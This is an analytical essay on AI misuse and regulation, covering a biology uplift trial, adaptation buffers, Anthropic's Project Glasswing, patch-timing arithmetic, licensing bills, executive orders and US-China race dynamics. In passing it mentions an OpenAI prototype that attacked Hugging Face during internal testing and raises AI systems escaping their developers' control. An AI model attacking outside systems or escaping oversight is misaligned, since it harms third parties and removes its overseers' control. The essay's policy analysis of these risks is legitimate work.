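Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. The ratio between these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the result is compatible with AI reducing it to under 2% or raising it to about 17%. Hong and colleagues had expected many more successes when they chose the sample size. At the rates they observed, they estimate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

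Other results show signs of a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% of people grew cells successfully, compared with 55% in the other group, and people with AI got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, though the uncertainty range included no effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

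The trial is good evidence that a model can score well on written biology questions without being able to turn a beginner into a virologist, but it doesn't show that AI is harmless in biology. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial didn't test how hard it is to get one, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider a major obstacle. All the models date from 2025, and the result doesn't cover later ones. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

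### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, took a middle position in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She distinguishes controlling the frontier from controlling a fixed capability. A government can keep watching the few companies at the frontier, but an ability such as helping a novice attack the power grid stays dangerous as it becomes cheaper to build. Toner therefore agrees with the open-source critics that permanent nonproliferation would become more invasive and less effective.

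She thinks many of those critics stop too early, because showing that a control won't work doesn't reduce the danger. She proposes using what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between a clear forecast that a dangerous capability is coming and the capability becoming widely available. In that time, a government could pay for better defensive software, stockpile protective equipment, or help power companies rework their security.

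A government can lengthen the buffer by using better forecasts and tests to start it earlier, or by delaying developers' publication of a new capability so that the buffer ends later. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. The trial's weak result doesn't contradict her, because a buffer starts with the warning, which can come before models have the ability.

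This is close to the view of Kapoor and Narayanan, who also accept that a delay can give defenders time to prepare. Toner is more willing than they are to delay the release of open models, and more candid about how her plan could fail. If AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive together, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." She is also much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control. Thompson's fear of self-improving AI is about this sort of world, and neither Toner nor Kapoor and Narayanan offer a defence that would keep up with it.

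### Project Glasswing

Anthropic has tried something like an adaptation buffer with its own model. In April 2026 it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access to the model to find flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. At launch, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and warned that defensive work might take years while AI advanced substantially within months.

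The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser. In June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations to the project, including some from the power, water and healthcare industries. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. In August it widened access further by adding the next version, Mythos 5, to its security product, as described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

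Repairs were much slower, especially in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By May 22 Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. In November Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record and only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he called this a staggering failure. The maintainer of curl, a program that moves data across the internet, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

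Garrity's comparison is too harsh. The 37,966 findings on Anthropic's dashboard (2026) include everything the model flagged before anyone checked it, so nobody should expect that many repairs. Without duplicates, withdrawn findings and those that maintainers hadn't yet received, about 5,100 remain, and maintainers had fixed about 4% of them. Many of those reports were also unverified, because some maintainers had asked for everything at once. The count of fixes leaves out the partners' repairs to their own products and some fixes that nobody announced. Still, it shows that a head start in finding flaws doesn't help much if the people who have to repair them are already overworked.

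Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 publicly listed flaws credited to Anthropic, or about 0.45%, and doubts that the danger was as great as the company suggested. Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities* reports that Microsoft counts roughly 2,000 exploited flaws among nearly 383,000 disclosed since 1999, or 0.5%. Attackers have therefore exploited a similar share of Anthropic's discoveries, though they have had less time to do so.

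A different objection is that withholding Mythos gave defenders less of a lead than Anthropic claimed. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the analyses Anthropic had published. The studies suggest that part of the lead had gone before the project began. They don't show that attackers already had an equivalent model, because analysing a known flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

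### When a head start is long enough

Suppose defenders get a new capability four months before attackers do. If they can repair every critical system in two months, they finish before attackers get it. If repairs take twelve months, attackers have eight months to exploit the systems not yet repaired. A restriction that lengthened the lead to seven months would make no difference in the first case, but would shorten that period to five months in the second.

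In practice organisations don't all finish on the same day. If half of them have made a repair after m days, and the rest continue at the same proportional rate, the share still exposed after t days is

2^(−t/m)

Windows workstations take a median of about two weeks to patch, according to Microsoft figures reported by Cybernews. Linux servers can take more than ten weeks and network appliances more than a year. The credit-rating company Moody's puts the median at 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. The table treats all of these as medians and counts a month as 30 days.

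| What needs repair | Assumed median | Still exposed after four months | Still exposed after seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows workstations | 2 weeks | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Linux servers | 10 weeks | 30% | 13% |
| Flaws known to be exploited | 87 days | 38% | 19% |
| Network appliances | 1 year | 80% | 67% |

Three more months of lead would halve the number of known exploited flaws still open, but would do nothing for workstations and little for network appliances. Faster repairs could achieve slightly more without restricting models. If the median repair time fell from 87 days to about 43, only 15% of these flaws would still be open after four months.

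More systems are exposed than the table suggests, because nobody can install a repair until someone has found the flaw, checked it and written the repair. If that takes two of the four months, 62% of the systems with an 87-day median are still exposed when attackers catch up. Attackers also learn where to look when a flaw is announced. Help Net Security reports that, among 43 newly exploited serious flaws that Rapid7 tracked, attacks began an average of three days after disclosure. An AI that finds thousands of flaws may therefore make organisations that are slow to install repairs less safe for a while, even if every finding leads to a repair. These organisations can limit the damage by first fixing the flaws that let an attacker take control of a system, because attackers exploit those disproportionately often.

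### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, favours a version of resilience that relies less on the state. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he called it "d/acc", for defensive (or "decentralised" or "differential") accelerationism. He wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier, such as cleaner indoor air, early detection of disease, secure software, and tools that help readers judge claims without a central censor. He thinks people who can easily defend themselves have less need of a powerful protector who might turn on them.

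Strengthening defences answers Howard's worry about concentrated power better than licensing does. An air filter, for example, protects a classroom without giving anyone authority over it. But developers can't always speed up defence without also speeding up attack, and defensive technologies take time to spread.

Buterin accepts that defenders may run out of time. In a 2025 sequel he wrote that if liability law proved too weak, he would favour a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI machines would need weekly approval from three international bodies. Each approval would cover every machine or none, so officials couldn't use it to favour one company or punish another. Like other proposed chip-based safeguards, this would need new hardware. It is also a far more drastic control than a licence for a few developers, though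 its purpose, like that of Toner's buffer, is to give defenders time.

### Who will build the defences

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have invested too little in resilience, and call the American record "underwhelming". They blame the number of people who have to cooperate. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to share information, and thousands of local bodies have to act on it, but a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. Restrictions also feel fairer to many people, because the companies that create the risk bear most of the burden.

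This admission weakens their case more than they acknowledge. Many critics think officials can't competently supervise a dozen AI developers, but resilience requires public bodies to secure every school, hospital and power grid. The security company Detectify studied 1,293 of its customers in the United States, Britain and the Nordic countries. Public bodies fixed 8.3% of their serious security flaws within 90 days, against 37.4% for technology companies, according to Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026). These customers may not be typical, and some of the flaws may matter little. But the reasons Detectify's chief executive gives for slow fixes apply widely, including old equipment, slow purchasing, and services that can't easily go offline.

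Some of the best defensive measures have features that Kapoor and Narayanan object to. A law requiring DNA companies to screen their orders would be precautionary, and it would burden firms that had done nothing wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan can fairly reply that screening costs little and that Congress could require it through ordinary legislation. Supporters of mandatory safety tests for the most capable models can say much the same about those tests, so the choice between resilience and restriction is often a matter of degree.

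Anthropic has paid for some of the work that governments have neglected. Its August announcement included a $35 million fund for open-source security. The company also gave early access to Mythos Preview, mainly to organisations whose software many others depend on. A school district benefits when one of these suppliers fixes a flaw, but the district still needs someone to install the update.

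## Licensing proposals and the laws passed instead

The licensing proposal that Howard, Narayanan and Kapoor attacked dates from the spring and summer of 2023, and no American legislature has enacted it. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* called this the centrepiece of his testimony. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, also asked the Senate for licensing. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences for developers that managed their risks, tested models before release and reported accidents.

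Fortune (2025) reported that by May 2025 Altman was asking the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". State legislators have moved in the same direction, away from requiring permission and towards requiring disclosure and audits.

### How a licence would work

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the white paper that provoked Howard, sets out how licensing might work. It offers options instead of a draft law, and recommends licensing only where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and milder rules look inadequate. Anderljung and colleagues thought licences might be too heavy a burden for the models of 2023.

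A company planning a very large training run would first apply for a development licence. It would have to show that it could protect the weights from theft, kept a register of safety incidents and had assessed the planned model's risks. The paper suggests a threshold that the company can calculate before training, such as 10^26 FLOP, so that it knows whether it needs a licence.

During and after training, the company would test whether the model had dangerous abilities, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, and whether it reliably did what people intended. Outside experts would also examine the model. Depending on the results, the company might release it freely, release it with safeguards, or withhold it. The company would need a second licence to release the model widely, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a new drug. After release, it would have to watch for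 new dangers and repeat the assessment if it found any. The regulator could inspect the company, publish its failures, fine it or revoke its licence.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted to license the development of models as well as their release, because someone could steal a model before its release and because companies use models internally that they may never sell. The second concern later proved justified when an OpenAI prototype attacked Hugging Face. Licensing research has precedents in American law, which requires special certificates for experimental aircraft and makes laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens register and accept inspections.

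The paper would count an ability as dangerous only if the model made harm significantly more likely than it already was. This standard is reasonable, but it makes an American regulator's decisions depend on which models foreign developers publish. Suppose the regulator refuses to license a model because it is too good at breaking into networks. If a Chinese developer publishes an equally good one five months later, the American model no longer adds much danger, and the regulator has little reason to keep refusing.

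### How the paper answered the proliferation objection

Anderljung and colleagues agree with their critics that models spread quickly, but they treat this as a reason to regulate early. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week people had posted them on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 training LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, though the imitation fell short of the original.

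For open models, the paper proposes something like the embargo that security researchers observe when they find a software flaw, keeping it secret until the company has had time to fix it. A developer might hold back the weights of a dangerous model until it could release them safely. The comparison works well if a fix is coming, but less well in biology, where nobody may ever be able to remove the danger.

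Developers might also move to a country with weaker rules. The paper proposes regulating the models that people in a country may use, so that a company gains nothing by moving its laboratory. This would work on a company that wants American customers, but not on one that gives its model away and doesn't mind who downloads it.

To allow for cheaper training, Anderljung and colleagues suggest that the compute threshold could fall automatically as algorithms improve. If it had started at 10^26 FLOP in July 2023 and fallen in line with a 2.8-fold yearly improvement, by the end of 2026 it would stand at

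10^26 / 2.8^3.5 ≈ 2.7 × 10^24

A run of that size costs a little under $4 million at the rental prices used earlier. The rule would apply to more companies every year, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

Another option in the paper is to require licences only for models likely to be more capable than any already shown to be safe. Fewer models would need a licence as more were shown to be safe. But the regulator would have to predict a model's performance before it was trained, and by the paper's own account a better algorithm or dataset could make that prediction wrong.

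The paper also concedes that if millions of people could build such models, governments might do better to regulate uses and protect against attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor already recommend something close to this. Much of the disagreement in 2023 was therefore about how soon training would become cheap enough for that many people, although Howard would have objected to the licence anyway because of the power it gives officials.

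### SB 1047 and SB 53

California came closest to turning these ideas into law. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. It required their developers to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. They could not release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage from events such as cyberattacks. Developers did not need official approval, so the bill did not create a licensing system, but they could face lawsuits if they misjudged whether a model was safe to release.

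Critics won several changes before the final vote. Open-source developers pointed out that they couldn't shut down copies on other people's computers, so legislators limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. Startups feared becoming responsible for models they had only adapted, and the bill was changed to exempt anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting one. In August 2024 legislators also removed a proposed state agency, the threat of perjury charges, and most of the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for some of these changes, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Fifteen months after Altman had asked for stricter rules, OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that Congress should make such rules.

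Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a risky setting.

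Newsom's reasons included two of the critics' arguments, that compute is a poor guide to danger and that the law should take account of how AI is used. He didn't cite the claim that AI can't be contained, and he said that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. His reasons would also justify opposite changes to the bill. If small models are dangerous too, the obvious change is to lower the threshold, which would burden the startups that had campaigned against the bill. But the bill should cover less if its rules are too strict for harmless uses of large models.

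A group of experts convened by Newsom recommended more transparency, and exactly a year after the veto he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but applies most of its duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish their approach to catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators dropped them.

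SB 53 avoids most of the objections to SB 1047. Startups are largely exempt, and a developer may publish a model's weights as long as it makes the required disclosures. The law is mainly meant to inform people, so it depends little on containment. But a company with a poor safety plan can mostly comply by publishing the plan and following it. The highest penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's requirements.

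### Federal pre-emption

Technology companies also complained that they might have to follow fifty different state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters in the Senate tried to save the ban by shortening it to five years, but the compromise collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The opposition was smaller than that count, since even Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter, voted to remove it once he had lost. But many Republicans did oppose the ban, partly because it threatened state laws protecting children and performers.

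In December 2025, President Trump tried instead to limit state AI laws through an executive order. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over those laws and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so whether the laws survive depends on judges and Congress.

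The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The law covers AI that helps decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan. It regulates uses of AI, the kind of regulation that the administration and many critics of licensing say they prefer. Judging by Ball and Ramakrishnan's objections to the Texas bill, companies might fight such a law anyway because it can reach many businesses.

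### The withdrawn order and the signed one

In spring 2026, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview alarmed the administration. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said on television that an executive order might require new models to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", which would have been a form of licensing. The advocacy group Encode recorded the remark.

The draft order that leaked in May was far milder. Developers could choose to give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and the draft explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing. Even so, the White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, with some invited executives already on their way to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces the decision to a call the president received that morning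 from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that voluntary review would become a licensing requirement in practice, slow American companies down and let China take the lead. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied against the draft, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a voluntary scheme can turn into a mandatory one, but argue that without it, officials would still get access to models through private arrangements with no fixed rules, and a government caught unprepared by an emergency would overreach. They also admit that the government might lack the staff for 90-day reviews. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had pointed out that companies recently released six models in three months. At that rate, six models would be under review at any time if each review took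 90 days, and two if it took 30.

A long review also shortens a developer's lead over open models. If the lead is four months, and the open model's developer learns nothing from the closed model's release, a 90-day wait leaves one month to sell a clearly better product, while a 30-day wait leaves three. The loss is smaller if the competitor relies on distillation, because it can't start copying the closed model until it's available.

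On June 2 Trump signed a nearly identical order with the 90 days cut to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are powerful enough to be covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can't prepare for the test because they aren't allowed to see it, although the government may share its assessments.

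The order's disclaimer says only that nothing "in this section" authorises a licensing requirement, and a later section says that the order doesn't reduce agencies' powers under other laws. The order therefore doesn't create a licence, but it doesn't stop an agency from creating one under another statute.

Participation may not feel very voluntary either, because a company that refuses risks closer national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation, as Mondaq notes. Adam Thierer, who advocates permissionless innovation, fears that officials will use open-ended orders like this one to influence much more than security. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order did almost nothing to protect Americans.

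### A licence by letter

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used an export law to require a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and access to them. Frazier and Rozenshtein's prediction of overreach came true in less than three weeks, even though the order they wanted was already in place.

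The United States had a licensing regime for one company, Anthropic, for eighteen days. The government first let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, according to DW. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "a license is no longer required", in a post quoted by Fox Business in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on standards and releases, including those of future models. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) calls the result "an ad hoc licensing regime" in which the government's word determines whether a model is secure.

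This control had almost none of the protections that Anderljung and colleagues considered necessary. The company had no published standard to meet, and no independent body explained what it had done wrong. Foreign governments also suffered, since some had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes new doubts among allies about relying on American technology.

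The episode is evidence against the claim that governments can't control AI, at least for closed models, because a single letter cut off access to a product for what Anthropic described as hundreds of millions of people. The episode also supports the claim that such control can be arbitrary.

### Auditors instead of licensing officials

Several proposals have private auditors check models. Illinois's 2026 law goes further than SB 53 by requiring audits of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* quotes Representative Lori Trahan, who drafted a bipartisan federal bill with Jay Obernolte, as saying that the government can't verify every model itself and shouldn't try. She wants it to accredit private organisations that would work inside the leading laboratories and call in federal or state enforcers when a company fell short.

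California's SB 813, as its sponsor drafted it in 2025, proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify AI developers. Certification would help a developer defend itself if someone later sued over an injury. This addresses the worry that officials lack expertise, but it gives developers a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the ratings turned out far too generous. The 2025 text of another California bill, AB 1405, addressed part of this problem by requiring AI auditors to register with the state and limiting their financial ties to the companies they audit.

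The White House Accord of September does less to prevent that kind of leniency, because no court can enforce the six companies' promise to hire outside auditors. Its main advantage is speed, since the companies could start work within months, while Congress might take years to pass a law. The president also gained some influence over the companies without accepting any limits on his own power, which should worry people who objected to the Fable letter.

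### The Sanders–Casar bill and Anthropic's draft

The strictest proposal of 2026, a bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes well beyond the white paper. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department has written its rules. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the penalties include up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute certain advanced models and approval before deploying them. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet or disabled.

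The definition of superintelligence is unusually broad. The word normally means AI far more capable than any human, but the summary includes systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. A court would have to decide which humans and which tasks count, and some companies would reasonably fear that the ban covered products they already sell. The pause also has no fixed end, so a future Congress could prolong it indefinitely by refusing to fund the department.

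Anthropic's draft bill is near the other extreme. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which is based on Politico's reporting, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. These thresholds are close to those in SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. Evaluators under the Commerce Department would assess the danger, but only a federal judge in Washington could stop the model, and no other department could request such an order.

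Sanders and Casar's bill puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to wait until officials are satisfied, while Anthropic's puts it on officials, who have to persuade a judge to stop the company from going ahead. If companies build 20 powerful models a year and one is dangerous, a test that detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones would flag an average of 0.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones, so about 70% of the flagged models would be safe. A licence would delay every flagged model. Anthropic's draft would let most of the safe ones through, but a judge might also allow the dangerous one because the evidence against it looked much like the evidence against the others.

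The word "imminent" could be the draft's biggest weakness. A model that would help someone build a biological weapon over the next eighteen months may not pose an imminent threat on the day the company publishes its weights, and once the threat is imminent, nobody can withdraw them. Truthout also notes that laboratories might pay the evaluators' salaries.

Anthropic would benefit directly from the draft. In June, the Commerce Department stopped access to the company's models with a letter. Under the draft, the department would have had to go to court first. Congress would still need to limit the department's export powers, or officials could keep using them instead. Anthropic's interest doesn't make the safeguard a bad one, though, and requiring the government to justify a refusal before a judge would also help the law survive a free-speech challenge.

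Neither bill is likely to become law soon. The Sanders–Casar bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it, and pending bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will control both houses, but they would need two-thirds of each to override a veto by Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

### Antitrust relief for open releases

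The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade rather than a prohibition. The leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including the copying of their models. In return for that protection, the proposal would require them to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators assess the risks.

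The institute's reason is that businesses can't plan around American open releases because they happen irregularly. Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. Among open models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese releases have very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones.

This would work rather like a voluntary licence. A laboratory whose model failed the evaluation couldn't publish it under the scheme, but a company that never joined would give up only the antitrust relief, so a reckless developer could stay out and publish anyway. The scheme would help ordinary customers most, by giving them a better alternative to models that are easy to hijack. The institute cites a government study in which OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek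 model tested. Such resistance protects a hospital from outsiders trying to misuse its AI system, but not from a criminal who downloads the model and retrains it.

The institute itself says the range of suitable models is narrow. They have to beat the Chinese alternatives, be safe to publish, and not reveal too much of what makes the companies' closed models valuable. The range could disappear if Chinese developers publish something dangerous, because an American model good enough to beat it might fail the safety evaluation.

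| Proposal | Who needs permission | Threshold | Who decides | Open weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White paper on licensing, 2023 | Developers, before wide release and perhaps before training | 10^26 FLOP as one option | A regulator | Developers hold back dangerous models | Never enacted |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Nobody | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Developers, who face audits and lawsuits | Allowed, with no duty to shut down other people's copies | Vetoed |
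| SB 53, 2025 | Nobody | 10^26 FLOP, plus $500 million in revenue for most duties | Developers | Allowed, with the same disclosures | In force |
| June order, 2026 | Nobody | A classified test of hacking ability | The NSA director decides which models are covered | No separate rule | In force, but voluntary |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Developers and distributors of certain advanced models | Technical criteria, with a total ban on superintelligence | A new federal department | Distribution needs authorisation | In committee |
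| Anthropic's draft, 2026 | Nobody | Imminent risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | A judge can block publication but can't recall copies | Draft |
| Manhattan Institute's trade | Laboratories that want antitrust relief | Capable enough to compete with Chinese models | Independent evaluators | Regular releases after evaluation | Proposal |

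### What a narrow licence could achieve

Suppose Congress designed a licence with the critics in mind. It might cover only companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI, the threshold Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. It would set published tests for a few severe dangers and treat a model as approved if the regulator didn't decide within 30 days. The regulator would have to give written reasons for any refusal, and the company could appeal to a court.

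This would meet several of the objections. Startups and university researchers wouldn't need a licence, and no official would have to monitor personal computers. Existing companies couldn't argue that the market had no need for a new competitor. A politician who wanted to punish a company would find it harder to use the licence, though the Fable letter and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic show that he might not need it. Congress would also have to narrow the powers used in those two cases.

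The critics' objection about knowledge would still apply, because published tests cover only dangers that people have already thought of. A company can also train its model to pass them. A licence required only at release would come too late to prevent accidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. A law could require isolation and monitoring without making anyone wait for permission.

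Requiring permission adds the power to stop a release before it happens. This power is less useful than it seems for a closed model, because the government can order the company to withdraw the model later. It is much more useful for an open-weight model, but only until a foreign developer publishes an equivalent.

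## International control and the problem of rival states

A licence that binds only American developers is much less effective once a Chinese developer publishes an equivalent model. Many opponents of regulation conclude more broadly that if one country restrains its AI companies, another will overtake it, so national control fails without global control. They say global control is either unattainable or would require a world authority more dangerous than AI itself.

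Unlike most arguments against regulation, this one can persuade people who consider AI extremely dangerous. Amodei accepts a version of it. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China.

### Racing and restraint as a game

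Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or race. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains its developers, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining its own. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining its developers. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both showed restraint. A promise doesn't help, because each state gains by breaking it.

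Now suppose that racing endangers everyone, perhaps because a company that rushes may lose control of its system. If either state races, both lose 2.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| A races | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

A now does better by restraint if B restrains its developers too, because 3 is more than 2. But if B races, A still does better by racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one the states end up with depends on what each expects of the other. If racing costs each state d, and A thinks B will show restraint with probability q, A should choose restraint when

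q > 1/d

With a cost of 2, restraint is the better choice for A only if A thinks B is more likely than not to hold back. With a cost of 4, a one-in-four chance that B will hold back is enough. With a cost of 1 or less, restraint is never the better choice, however much A trusts B.

Restraint requires both states to believe that AI is dangerous. If A puts the harm at 2 and B puts it at 0.5, B will race whatever A does, and A will race because it knows this. A therefore has a selfish reason to show B its evidence that AI is dangerous, even while the two compete.

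Inspections can make restraint worthwhile even for states that see no shared danger. In the first table, suppose that inspectors catch a cheating state with probability v, early enough for the other state to start racing as well. A cheater who is caught gets 1 instead of 4, so cheating is worth 4 − 3v on average. If v is above one third, this is less than the 3 the state would get from restraint. But if winning the race is worth 10 instead of 4, inspectors have to catch more than about 78% of cheaters in time. Inspections therefore have to be much better if the winner is expected to gain permanent military superiority, as Amodei fears, than if it is expected to gain only a few years of strong exports.

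The game also treats restraint as a single choice, but many rules would hardly slow a country down. Requiring companies to protect their model weights from theft helps the leading country stay ahead. Reporting accidents takes very little time, and a 30-day review shortens the lead by a month at most. The rival-state argument is strong against a long pause by one country but weak against rules like these.

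It is also unclear whether China would leave its own companies unregulated. It has required security assessments of many public chatbots since 2023, though largely to control political content, and it now proposes to require licenses to export some model weights.

### How large a lead is enough

A country with a six-month lead can work at half speed for a year before a rival working at full speed catches up. The lead will last longer if the rival depends partly on copying the leader's work, because the rival will have less to copy and will slow down too.

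Several people in Washington told Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, that the United States should widen its lead over China so that it could then slow down. Qian asked them how big a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones on Epoch's capability index, yet people in Washington keep describing China as catching up or about to win.

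Qian argues that few of China's other often-cited advantages matter here. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace missing chips. A few famous researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China's advantage in data is also doubtful, because only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese and laboratories in both countries train mostly on the same Western websites.

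Qian is right that a government can wait forever for a lead if it never says how large the lead must be. But a lead of several months is short if making AI safe takes years. The evidence shows that China isn't about to overtake the United States, which is reassuring if a slowdown is brief but much less so if it is long.

Fear of a rival can also persist after the evidence for it is gone. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs taken over the next year showed that the Soviets had very few and that the United States was ahead, but Kennedy still built hundreds more.

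### The nuclear precedent

Governments have tried before to control a dangerous technology worldwide. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working.

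The Soviet Union wanted to ban atomic bombs first and discuss inspections later. It was also secretly building its own bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. The negotiations failed, and the Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949.

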